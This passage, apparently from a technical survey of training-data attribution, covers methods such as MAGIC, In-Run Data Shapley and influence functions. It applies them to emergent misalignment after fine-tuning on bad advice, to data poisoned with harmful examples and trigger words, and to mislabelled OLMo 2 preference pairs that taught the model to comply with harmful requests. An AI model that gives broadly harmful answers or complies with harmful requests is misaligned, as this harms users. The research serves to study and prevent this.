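This gives an answer to the question about batches that TracIn left open. Suppose θ is 0, the loss on the dangerous answer is ½(θ − 1)², and a batch contains two copies of a post whose target is also 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, one copy alone moves θ to 0.5 and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.125, a drop of 0.375. Both together move θ to 1 and lower the loss to 0, so the second copy adds only 0.125. Averaging over the two orders gives each copy 0.25, and the total is the actual drop of 0.5. TracIn's linear formula gives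 each copy 0.5, so its total is twice the actual drop. For small steps, the interaction between the copies becomes negligible and the two methods nearly agree.

Like TracIn, however, In-Run Data Shapley measures an example's effect on the loss at the step where the example is used. If the post lowers the loss on the dangerous answer at step 1,000 and later training reverses this, the post keeps its credit and the later examples receive negative values. Data Value Embedding would instead assign the post almost no effect on the answer. Both methods describe this particular run, but they can disagree about the same occurrence of the post because only Data Value Embedding accounts for how later training changes the post's effect.

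### This model or the average model

SOURCE estimates an average effect over possible batch selections, while the methods in the last section fix the selection. Ilyas and Engstrom explain the difference by dividing a method's expected squared error into two parts. The first is the distance between the prediction and the average outcome, which a better method can reduce. The second is the variance of the outcome across training runs, which a better method can't reduce but fixing every random choice removes. For example, if removing a document leaves the model with a loss of 2 in half of all runs and 3 in the other half, the best prediction is 2.5, which is off by 0.5 in every run.

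In this single-model setting, MAGIC calculates the exact derivative of an output with respect to the weight of every training example. It starts from the final model and works back through the run. At each step, it reloads the parameters and the batch, computes how much the output depends on the weight of each example in the batch, and then carries the output's dependence on the parameters and Adam's running averages back one more step. An example's score is the sum of the contributions from its occurrences, so one could also keep the contributions separate.

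Besides the image classifier, Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on language models. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, on instructions, and predicted how its loss on multiple-choice questions would change if they removed random 1% subsets of the data and retrained. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses was 0.97. Two earlier methods, EK-FAC and TRAK, did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, while those of the other methods were off by at least a factor of ten.

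The earlier methods predict average behaviour, which may explain part of the gap. MAGIC also became less accurate when up to 20% of the data was removed. The derivative gives a straight-line approximation that is good for small changes in the weights around the original run, but not for removing a large group. A test with random 1% subsets doesn't establish how well MAGIC would predict the effect of removing one post, or a group of posts that all teach the same thing.

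Explaining one output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and each further output takes as much again. Training must also respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, which ordinary training often doesn't. One remedy is to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but then one can't attribute anything to the data in those steps. This is a serious limitation if Wang and colleagues are right that the earliest data has an unusually large influence.

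### Effects on the range of outcomes

Averages can hide a third kind of effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) compares the whole distribution of outputs over training runs with and without an example. One can measure the difference by the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far one would have to move the outcomes to turn one distribution into the other.

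In a small regression problem, removing one example changed the mean prediction the most, while removing a different example produced the greatest Wasserstein distance. Removing the second example shifted the mean only moderately but made the predictions vary much more between runs. In another experiment, the researchers used influence functions to pick handwritten digits whose removal should reduce the variance without changing the mean much, and retraining confirmed this.

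For harmful outputs, a change in the spread across runs could matter more than a change in the average. Suppose models trained on some dataset give dangerous advice in 30% of their answers on average, and the developer considers 70% or more a disaster. If the share is normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a disaster almost never happens. If adding a document raises the standard deviation to 20 points without changing the average, a disaster happens in about one run in 44. A linear datamodeling score would not reflect this change because it uses average outcomes.

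Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found a new justification for influence functions. Consider one direction with curvature *h*, and suppose that an example with gradient *g* appears in every batch. Let *r* be the difference that removing a small part of the example's weight has made to the parameters so far, per unit of weight removed. At each step, the existing difference shrinks and the example adds a new push:

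$$r_{t+1} = (1 - \eta h)\, r_t + \eta g$$

With η = 0.1, *h* = 2 and *g* = 1, the values are 0.1, 0.18, 0.244 and so on, approaching 0.5. At this limit, the decay and the new push cancel, so $r = g/h$, which is the influence function. The limit doesn't depend on the learning rate or the initial parameters.

The general proof allows the loss to have several minima. It assumes random batches from a fixed dataset, suitably decreasing learning rates, a run that reaches a local minimum, and certain conditions on the curvature there. Unrolled differentiation then approaches the influence function plus a remainder in the flat directions, where the run's history can still matter. In a regression test, the correlation between the two methods reached about 0.9 late in training, and the remainder hardly affected the predictions. A second proof treats the final parameters as a random draw in which lower-loss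 parameters are more likely, and gives a similar formula.

This result makes it less surprising that influence functions work at all in neural networks. It also clarifies the Hal scene's lack of a date, because the timing of any one occurrence stops mattering when training returns to an example repeatedly until the run converges. A language model that passes over its data once and stops early doesn't meet these conditions, so the result doesn't justify ignoring when the model trained on a document.

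### Errors in the estimates and in the tests

Trajectory-based methods make assumptions about the run that are often false. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting errors by skipping a single occurrence of an example, repeating the rest of the run and comparing the outcome with the prediction. The most important mismatch was the optimizer. The standard formula assumes simple gradient descent, but most developers train with AdamW, a variant of Adam. The formula leaves out how skipping an example changes AdamW's running averages and the scale of later updates. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) raises the same problem for In-Run Data Shapley.

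Deng and colleagues corrected the formula by tracking how the change affects AdamW's stored averages as well as the parameters. The table gives some of the rank correlations between the predicted and actual effects.

| Model | Learning rate | Formula for simple gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image classifier | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
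| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correction helped in every case, but some correlations remained low. Most of the remaining error came from treating each update as a linear function of the parameters. The error in each step grows with the learning rate, and these errors accumulate across steps, so the estimate gets worse the further an occurrence is from the end of the run. The post would be harder to score at step 1,000 than at step 9,000, and such scores are least reliable at the very start of training, where Wang and colleagues found high influence. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the size of the error without retraining, and its estimates had correlations of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the actual errors.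 An investigator could use these estimates to decide whether to trust the score for a particular occurrence.

These correlations are lower than MAGIC's, but the tests differ. Deng and colleagues ranked the effects of single occurrences, while Ilyas and Engstrom removed many examples at once and adapted training to make it smooth.

The retraining tests have errors of their own. Vary and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in retrained models comes from the random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) and how much from the choice of training subset. The ratio of the first variance to the second was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for a text classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2. If λ is this ratio and one averages *R* retrained models for each subset, the measured correlation is approximately

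$$\frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}} .$$

On CIFAR-10, a method that predicted the average outcomes perfectly would therefore score only about 0.48 with one model per subset and 0.77 with the usual five, so a mediocre score may be due to noise in the test rather than a poor method. Two models per subset are enough to estimate this noise and correct for it. The correction removed much of a bias that remained even after averaging 20 models.

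A single document usually changes a model much less than a random subset does, so the noise is much larger relative to the effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that attribution methods seem to fail at predicting leave-one-out effects because the tests are too noisy, and that the methods can predict the shift in the distribution well. This explanation seems right for tests that average over seeds, but it can't explain the errors that Deng and colleagues found, because they kept the rest of the run the same.

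### Causes that vanish on average

Single examples often have no clear effect when averaged over seeds. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, trained small image classifiers with and without each training image and tested whether the average effect on each test image differed from zero. Small p-values indicate a clear effect, and the usual threshold is 0.05. With 150 training images of handwritten digits, the average p-value was 0.025 when only batch composition varied, but 0.331 when the initial parameters varied. With 500 images from CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.487 and 0.692. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting an attribution only when the effect is consistent despite the noise, which they found to be rare.

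But the average effect can be zero even when the effect in every run is large. Suppose there are only two possible seeds, both equally likely. With the first, the model gives the dangerous answer 80% of the time if it trained on the forum post and 10% of the time if it didn't. With the second, the percentages are reversed. The average effect of the post is then zero. Distributional attribution would also miss the post's effect on each run, because half of the runs produce an 80% model and half a 10% model with or without the post. The 70-point difference appears only when we compare runs with the same seed.

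If the deployed model came from the first seed, the post seems to be a cause of its dangerous answers. On Lewis's account of causation, what happens with another seed is irrelevant. Similarly, a drug that saves half of the patients and kills the other half has no average effect on survival, but it still causes deaths.

A fixed seed can make the counterfactual test too easy to pass. Training may be so sensitive that any small disturbance at step 1,000 would have led to a different model. The dangerous answer would then depend as much on the recipe and the football report in the same batch as on the post. An investigator could check this by keeping the seed and removing other documents from that step, one at a time. If 40 of 100 removals also prevent the dangerous answer, what the post says about painkillers explains very little. If none do, the post's content probably mattered in this run,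 even if it would have had the opposite effect in another.

The investigator should also try removing the post in different ways, such as leaving its place in the batch empty, filling it with another document, or moving all the later documents up by one, because a sensitive run could respond differently to each. Even repeating a run without any changes can give slightly different results because of how graphics processors round and order their calculations, though Deng and colleagues found the effect small in their experiments.

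If a training example's effect passes these checks, the example is a cause of this model's output, and Nguyen and colleagues' recommendation is too strict for such cases. The recommendation is better suited to a developer deciding what to remove before training the next model. In the two-seed example, removing the post would be as likely to create the problem as to prevent it. The checks are feasible for a short fine-tuning run, but for pretraining they would mean repeating most of the run a hundred times.

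## Bad advice that makes a model harmful in other domains

Researchers have used repeated fine-tuning runs to study emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on harmful data from one narrow domain. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o and other models on code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic answers to general questions. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational.

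*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) produced the effect under other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains the effect in terms of personas. A model learns from its training text to act like different types of people, some helpful and honest, others careless or misleading. Training on wrong answers in one area can then bring out one of the worse personas everywhere, presumably one that the model acquired in pretraining.

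Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning is an easy way to establish that the bad data as a whole caused the change, but finding out whether some examples contributed more to it than others is harder.

### Scoring each piece of advice

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice and, in separate runs, on wrong advice about cars or education. They trained with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and adjusts a much smaller set of added ones. Each example occurred once in a run, and with batches of 16, a run had about 369 steps.

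They then asked the model 44 questions, ten times each, ranging from what it would do as ruler of the world to how to put out a pan of burning oil. Another language model, Qwen 3 32B, scored each answer from 0 to 9 for alignment with human values, and scores below 3 counted as misaligned. Qwen rated more than 95% of the answers as aligned before fine-tuning, and about 45% as misaligned after training on the career advice.

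An influence function needs the gradient of the behaviour, but a judge's verdict on a finished answer has no gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Paulo and colleagues solved this with a technique from reinforcement learning. They took the gradient of each answer's log-probability and weighted it by how far the answer's score was from the average for that question. Apart from scaling, the gradient of misalignment is

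$$-\sum_{q} \sum_{j=1}^{10} (s_{qj} - \bar{s}_q)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y_{qj} \mid q)$$

where $y_{qj}$ is the *j*th answer to question *q*, $s_{qj}$ is its score and $\bar{s}_q$ is the average score for that question.

Suppose there are only two answers to the question about burning oil. One recommends covering the pan and scores 8, and the other recommends throwing water on it and scores 0. Subtracting the average of 4 gives weights of 4 and −4. The minus sign makes the gradient point towards the dangerous answer and away from the safe one. Both answers give advice in English, and the parts of their gradients that reflect these shared features largely cancel. Without subtracting the average, a training example could score highly just for teaching the model to give advice.

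Paulo and colleagues scored each training example by combining this gradient with the example's own gradient, using the EK-FAC approximation from the shutdown case. A simpler score that needs less compute, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients at the end of training, worked almost as well.

### Removing a fifth of the data

For each retraining test, Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models, using four sets of initial values for the added parameters and three data orders. With 440 answers per model, a rate near 45% could have a standard error of up to 2.4 percentage points from random sampling of the answers alone. Averaging 12 models reduces this to about 0.7 points, not counting real differences between the models. Because the results are averages, they don't establish which examples misaligned any particular model.

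For comparison, Paulo and colleagues ranked the data with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses. It labelled all the bad advice unsafe, so they ranked the examples by the probability it assigned to that label. Each removal below is 20% of the career advice, or 1,180 examples.

| Examples removed | Misalignment rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | About 45% |
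| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

The results barely changed when the researchers repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps the same, so shorter training doesn't explain them. Ranking the examples by length or by training loss had little or no predictive value. The scores worked about as well when the researchers calculated them from half of the questions and tested the models on all 44.

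The scores therefore identify real differences between examples, but they don't identify a small group of examples responsible for the misaligned answers. A model trained without the 1,180 most influential examples still gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time.

The most influential examples include advice to avoid all formal education in digital marketing and post on social media at random, and advice to wait for an invitation to lead a research team at NASA. Some of the least influential are almost reasonable. They include recommending a beginner's course to an experienced software engineer who asked for an advanced one, and advising someone moving into sales to read about negotiation and practise on friends. A language model's ratings of the examples for wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but selecting data by these ratings changed the misalignment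 rate less than selecting it by influence. Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

### Why weak examples still misalign a model

Training on a random 5% of the data (295 examples) misaligned the model slightly more than training on the full dataset did. One could therefore delete 95% of the examples at random without reducing the harm. The choice of examples mattered more in these small datasets, where one selection of 5% produced a misalignment rate of up to 60% and another only 20%.

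Paulo and colleagues also sorted the data by influence, divided it into ten equal groups and trained on each group separately. Compared with training on a random tenth, the rate was about 20 points higher for the most influential tenth and about 20 points lower for the least influential. The groups in between followed the same trend, though not perfectly, so the scores are informative about ordinary examples as well as extreme ones.

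One pass over 1% of the data had little effect. This is only 59 examples, or four batches, and the learning rate normally takes ten steps to reach its maximum. When the researchers repeated each example about 100 times to match the number of updates in the full run, the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment, while the least influential 1% produced hardly any. Because repetition changed the result, it matters here whether one counts examples or occurrences.

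Removing the least influential fifth of the data raises the misalignment rate, yet training on that fifth alone still misaligns the model. A model with one parameter can show both effects. Let θ be the harmfulness of the model's answers, starting at 0. The target *y* is 1 for blatantly bad examples and 0.4 for mildly bad ones, and the loss on each example is ½(θ − *y*)². Training to the minimum loss makes θ the average of the targets.

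If 80% of the examples are blatant and 20% are mild, θ ends at 0.88. Removing a random fifth of the data leaves θ at 0.88. Removing all the mild examples raises it to 1, and removing the same number of blatant ones lowers it to 0.85. A mild example has an influence of 0.4 − 0.88 = −0.48, because giving it more weight would lower θ. But training on the mild examples alone raises θ from 0 to 0.4.

The same could be true of the bad advice. Mildly bad advice could make an aligned model more harmful, but make a model that has already learned from the blatant examples less harmful. Paulo and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They did find that models trained on the least influential fifth of the data learned the narrow task less thoroughly, giving bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset.

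The dataset is highly redundant, since small random samples are enough to produce the harm. The least influential examples would cause misalignment by themselves, but they reduce it when the rest of the data is present. Removing them makes the model more misaligned, so they aren't redundant causes of the 45% rate. Influence scores measure only an example's effect alongside the rest of the data, so a low score doesn't prove that the example is safe.

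### Disagreement between models

Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten other Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. All became more misaligned after training on the bad advice, but the examples that mattered most varied from model to model. For the car advice, the rank correlation between two models' influence scores was usually between 0.3 and 0.6, and for the career and education advice it was sometimes negative. The correlation between two runs of the same model with different seeds was 0.75 to 0.85, so randomness in training accounts for only part of the variation between models.

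Retraining suggests that much of the disagreement is real, though some could come from errors in the scores, which are estimates. When the researchers filtered OLMo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama models, the misalignment rate usually moved in the expected direction, but by less than with OLMo's own scores. Filtering also worked best for Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B when it used each model's own scores.

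An example's influence therefore depends partly on the model that learns from it, so a developer can't measure it once and treat the result as a permanent property of the example. This also limits what outsiders can learn from a proxy model. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Paulo and colleagues found no clear evidence that models of the same family agree more closely than models of different families, and scores from a different family sometimes transferred just as well.

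### Finding harmful data is not the same as finding causes

WildGuard may have done badly because the dataset contained only bad advice, with no good advice to separate from it. Paulo and colleagues therefore trained models on an equal mixture of good and bad advice. They measured how well each method separated the two by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one. WildGuard's AUC was 0.9998 and EK-FAC's was 0.9171.

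Removing the 20% of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top 20%, although WildGuard's selection contained more bad advice. This suggests that finding causes takes more than finding bad advice. The difference was small, however, and models trained on only the 20% that either method ranked as safest didn't become misaligned. A good classifier of harmful content may therefore be enough for cleaning a mixed dataset, but it is much less useful for explaining which of many bad examples had the most effect.

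Many tests of attribution measure only the ability to find bad data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, planted 250 harmful examples among 4,750 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned three models on the mixture. They then tried to find the planted examples with a method called RepT, which uses activations, the numbers that a model computes at its intermediate layers as it processes text. RepT describes each example by two lists of numbers:

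- the activations at the last token of the prompt, which reflect the request
- the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the response, which gives the change that would make the response more likely

RepT joins the lists and ranks the training examples by how closely they match the harmful output. Depending on the model, 96.6% to 99.2% of the 250 top-ranked examples were planted. The share was 10% to 23% with an ordinary influence function, and guessing would give 5%. RepT was also nearly perfect at finding examples with a planted trigger word.

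A comparison that doesn't rely on RepT shows that the planted group caused the harm. Models fine-tuned on clean data gave harmful responses to at most 11.4% of the test requests, compared with at least 99.2% for models fine-tuned on the mixture. RepT's precision measures how well it separates the group from ordinary instructions, which it could do by recognising harmful requests, regardless of which ones affected the model most. On the career advice, where every example is bad, even a random ranking would have perfect precision. To show that RepT can rank causes within such a group, researchers would need a retraining test that compares its top-ranked examples with other harmful ones.

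### Choosing the effect

Emergent misalignment covers many different answers, so an investigator has to decide what counts as one effect as well as what counts as one cause. The effect could be a single answer about burning oil or the model's general tendency to give harmful answers. To test whether the tendency behaves like a single effect, Paulo and colleagues divided their questions into everyday advice, personality and worldview, and safety, then calculated influence from one group at a time. Scores from any group predicted which training examples would raise misalignment on the other groups almost as well as those groups' own scores did. This supports treating the tendency as one effect, at least for these datasets.

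An alternative is to attribute something inside the model. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that scores for a single output tend to favour training text that shares its words. They therefore replace the output with a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept, such as "evil". If *v* is this direction and $a(x; \theta)$ are the activations at one layer for some text *x*, the score of a training example *z* is

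$$-\nabla_\theta \bigl[v \cdot a(x; \theta)\bigr]^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z; \theta)$$

This is the influence function from the shutdown case, except that the behaviour is now the strength of the concept while the model processes *x*.

In one example, a fine-tuned model gave an answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence traced it to data about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, nearly all of it from the half of the dataset that the researchers had made harmful.

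For its retraining tests, *Concept Influence* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half normal and half bad examples. The bad examples contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in arithmetic problems. In all four datasets, removing the examples that the Concept Influence method ranked highest reduced the "evil" score that a judge gave the model more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10–20% often made the model more evil than training on everything. With insecure code, the evil score was about 1% for the full dataset and about 10% for the selected part, according to FAR.AI's summary of the paper.

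Concept Influence is no faster than an ordinary influence function. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with the new method and 1,161 with the old one, not counting the work of approximating the inverse Hessian. Kowal and colleagues get their large gains in speed from two simplifications. If one replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix and ignores differences in how the parameters affect the activations for different texts, the score reduces to roughly

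$$v \cdot \bigl[a(\text{prompt, training response}) - a(\text{prompt, model's own response})\bigr]$$

This is the projection difference, which took 142 seconds. The vector filter leaves out the model's own response and took 57 seconds, about one-twentieth of the time an influence function took.

The simplifications can change which example ranks higher. Suppose one training response has an "evil" activation of 6, and the model's own response to that prompt has 5.5. For another prompt, the figures are 4 and 1. The vector filter ranks the first example higher (6 against 4), while the projection difference ranks the second higher (3 against 0.5) because training on it would change the model more. In the experiments, both shortcuts worked well when the bad data resembled the test questions. They were less reliable for the arithmetic mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely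 to find the bad examples.

The vector filter did best in a more realistic test, on conversations that volunteers had written to train an assistant. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same score for following instructions and an evil score of 0.8.

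Choosing an internal direction as the effect makes sense only if that direction drives the behaviour. There is some evidence for this in emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identifies a "toxic persona" feature that became more active when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect. Other features also matter. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that strengthening some of the features that had become less active in misaligned models made those models aligned again, although suppressing the same features in the original model often did little to misalign it. Training on bad advice could therefore do harm partly by weakening helpful features, and attribution based on the "evil" direction alone might miss some of that effect.

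*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* uses a broader internal target, a formula that predicts from 75 features how likely a model is to refuse a prompt. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into parts that people can often label, such as "violent scene requests". If *X* contains the features' activations for a set of test prompts, and *Y* the log-probabilities of the response "I can't", the formula's coefficients are

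$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

where λ keeps the coefficients from becoming too large. The researchers call *W* the model's refusal policy. To attribute it, they take one training step on an example, measure how *X* and *Y* change, and calculate the resulting change in *W*. An example can thus alter the policy by changing how the model represents the prompts or how likely it is to refuse them.

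One training example can have several effects by this measure. An example that taught Llama 3.2 3B to refuse to write a story about murdering a warthog made violent scenes more predictive of refusal, as expected. It also made requests to describe religious and ethnic groups more predictive of refusal, and requests about copyright permission slightly more predictive of compliance. Whether the example did what the developer wanted depends on which of these coefficients one looks at.

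The researchers used such profiles to flag examples that seemed to affect the wrong features, and people then reviewed the flagged examples. After fine-tuning on all 200 examples, the model had an accuracy of 79.5% on a test of whether it refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. Removing the examples that the reviewers rejected raised the accuracy to 84.0%, slightly below the 85.0% before fine-tuning. The researchers used only one random seed and didn't compare the result with removing random examples, so the improvement may not be due to which examples were removed.

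The policy also describes the model poorly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. On a balanced set of harmful prompts, its accuracy was 63.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. A training example could therefore change the policy considerably without much changing what the model refuses, or change the model's refusals through features the policy leaves out.

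## Mislabelled preference pairs in OLMo 2

The data in this case came from a developer's ordinary attempt to make a model more helpful, whereas in the emergent misalignment experiments researchers supplied the harmful data themselves. In February 2026, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri reported in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* that OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests when the user added a harmless formatting instruction. The checkpoint from just before preference training refused these requests even with the instruction, and both versions refused them without it.

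Xiao and Aranguri measured this with 120 prompts from a public collection of real conversations, sampling 100 responses to each. GPT-5-mini, used as a judge, rated 7.6% of the responses as harmful. The rate varied widely between prompts, and for one of them the model complied in 95% of its responses. The overall rate was about 25% for the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2.

### How the grading came to favour compliance

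A preference pair consists of a prompt *x*, an accepted response $y_a$ and a rejected response $y_r$. OLMo 2's developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), trained the model on such pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). If $\pi_0$ gives the probabilities of the checkpoint at the start of this stage and $\pi_\theta$ those of the model in training, the loss on a pair is

$$\log\bigl(1 + e^{-\beta m}\bigr), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_a \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_a \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}$$

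where β is a positive constant. The margin *m* starts at 0 and rises as the accepted response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. If the accepted response complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses, lowering the loss makes the model favour compliance.

Ai2 produced the pairs automatically. For each prompt, several models from a pool of 20 wrote responses, and GPT-4o graded them. The highest-graded response became the accepted one, and another picked at random from the rest became the rejected one. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes what appears to be the same procedure in more detail. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, and Ai2 averaged the four scores.

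None of these criteria concerns harm. Suppose a refusal scores 1 each for helpfulness and instruction-following and 5 each for honesty and truthfulness, for an average of 3. A harmful response in the requested format might score 5 each for the first two and 4 each for the other two, for an average of 4.5, and so become the accepted response. A compliant response can also earn points by following a formatting instruction, which may be why the model learned to comply when the prompt contained one. But the grader did not always prefer compliance, and the data also contains many pairs in which the accepted response refuses.

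Other preference datasets have similar faults. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a language model to check two of them and found that the accepted response was unsafe in 82.2% of pairs from one and 6.6% from the other. In the first dataset, the label marked the safer of the two responses, even if both were harmful.

### Comparing activations

To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri first collected examples of the behaviour. They had another model write 8,000 harmful requests, then sampled responses from both checkpoints with and without formatting instructions. They kept the 150 prompts that led to harmful responses only from the later checkpoint and only with a formatting instruction.

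For each of the 150, they ran the new harmful response and the old refusal through the earlier checkpoint. They averaged the activations at layer 20 over the tokens of each response and subtracted the refusal's average from the harmful response's. The mean of the 150 differences is the probe vector, *b*. They then did the same for each of the 378,341 preference pairs, subtracting the rejected response's activations from the accepted response's to get a vector *d*. A pair's score is the cosine similarity

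$$\frac{d \cdot b}{\lVert d \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. With only two activations and a probe vector of (3, 4), a pair with the difference (6, 8) would score 1, and one with (8, −6) would score 0. Switching the labels of the first pair would change its difference to (−6, −8) and its score to −1.

This method resembles the projection difference that Kowal and colleagues used, and it needs no gradients. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give a theoretical reason to compare responses this way. Preference training approximates the problem of maximising a reward *r* while staying close to the original model, and the solution is

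$$\pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

If a property is more common in accepted responses than in rejected ones, the reward implied by the data includes that property, and training makes responses with it more likely. Sun, Conmy and Engels found evidence for this in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*. They compared activations on the preference data to predict how DPO would change the values that OLMo 3 7B expresses, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes.

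The highest-ranked pairs had harmful or explicit prompts, often with detailed instructions about tone and format, and the accepted response complied while the rejected one refused. Calling these pairs mislabelled assumes that the model should have refused. That isn't obvious for every pair, since one of the top five prompts was a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. In one of the five lowest-ranked pairs, the accepted response was a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme.

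### Finding behaviours without specifying them

The probe requires examples of a known behaviour. To look for unknown behaviours, Xiao and Aranguri took random user prompts and computed a vector for the difference between the old and new responses to each. They compared these vectors with the vectors for a random sample of preference pairs, which gave a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each pair. They then used Ward's method, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups, to reorder the table so that similar rows were together and similar columns were together.

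Blocks of high similarity showed which pairs matched which changes in behaviour. One block corresponded to heavier use of bold text and another to longer replies to greetings. Two others contained harmful requests that the model had started to comply with. The preferred response in the matching pairs was compliance in one of these blocks and refusal in the other, so the dataset's labels contradicted each other.

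The researchers had already noticed the effect of formatting instructions while reading user prompts, and they don't claim that clustering alone would have identified it. The blocks mixed prompts with and without such instructions, and people had to interpret the blocks. OLMo 3 is a better example of discovery. There, the same procedure pointed to harmful role-play, and the rate of harmful responses on the prompts in that block rose from 39.3% before DPO to 70.0% afterwards.

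### Removing pairs and switching their labels

Xiao and Aranguri tested the ranking by removing the top pairs or swapping their accepted and rejected responses, then repeating DPO from the same checkpoint. They compared the probe's ranking with two others. One used a language model's ratings of how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. The other used LESS, which compares the gradients of training examples with the gradient of the behaviour at several checkpoints. These checkpoints came from a short training run on 5% of the pairs.

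The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after retraining, compared with 7.6% for the unmodified data.

| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Gradients | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Judge | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Probe | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 1.7 |

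The probe gave the lowest rates, but only when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data. The judge and the gradients did better when they removed 3,000. Removing random pairs gave rates between 6.7% and 8.2%, so differences of about a percentage point between methods may be due to chance. The gradient ranking did worse when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs than when they removed 12,000. If this wasn't chance, the additional 18,000 probably included pairs that had helped train the model to refuse.

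Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. These figures exclude building the probe, which required generating 3.2 million responses and rating them for toxicity. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, but the judge didn't need them.

The DPO loss may explain why switching a pair can have a larger effect than removing it. An original pair pushes *m* upwards with strength $\beta/(1 + e^{\beta m})$, while a switched pair pushes it downwards with strength $\beta/(1 + e^{-\beta m})$. At the start of training, when *m* is 0, both strengths are $\beta/2$, so reversing a pair's push by switching it is twice as large a change as cancelling the push by removing the pair.

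This can't be the whole explanation, because switching the probe's top 3,000 or 12,000 pairs had less effect than removing them. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that it takes a minimum number of correctly labelled pairs to overcome the remaining bad ones, but this doesn't explain why removal worked better, since removal adds no correctly labelled pairs.

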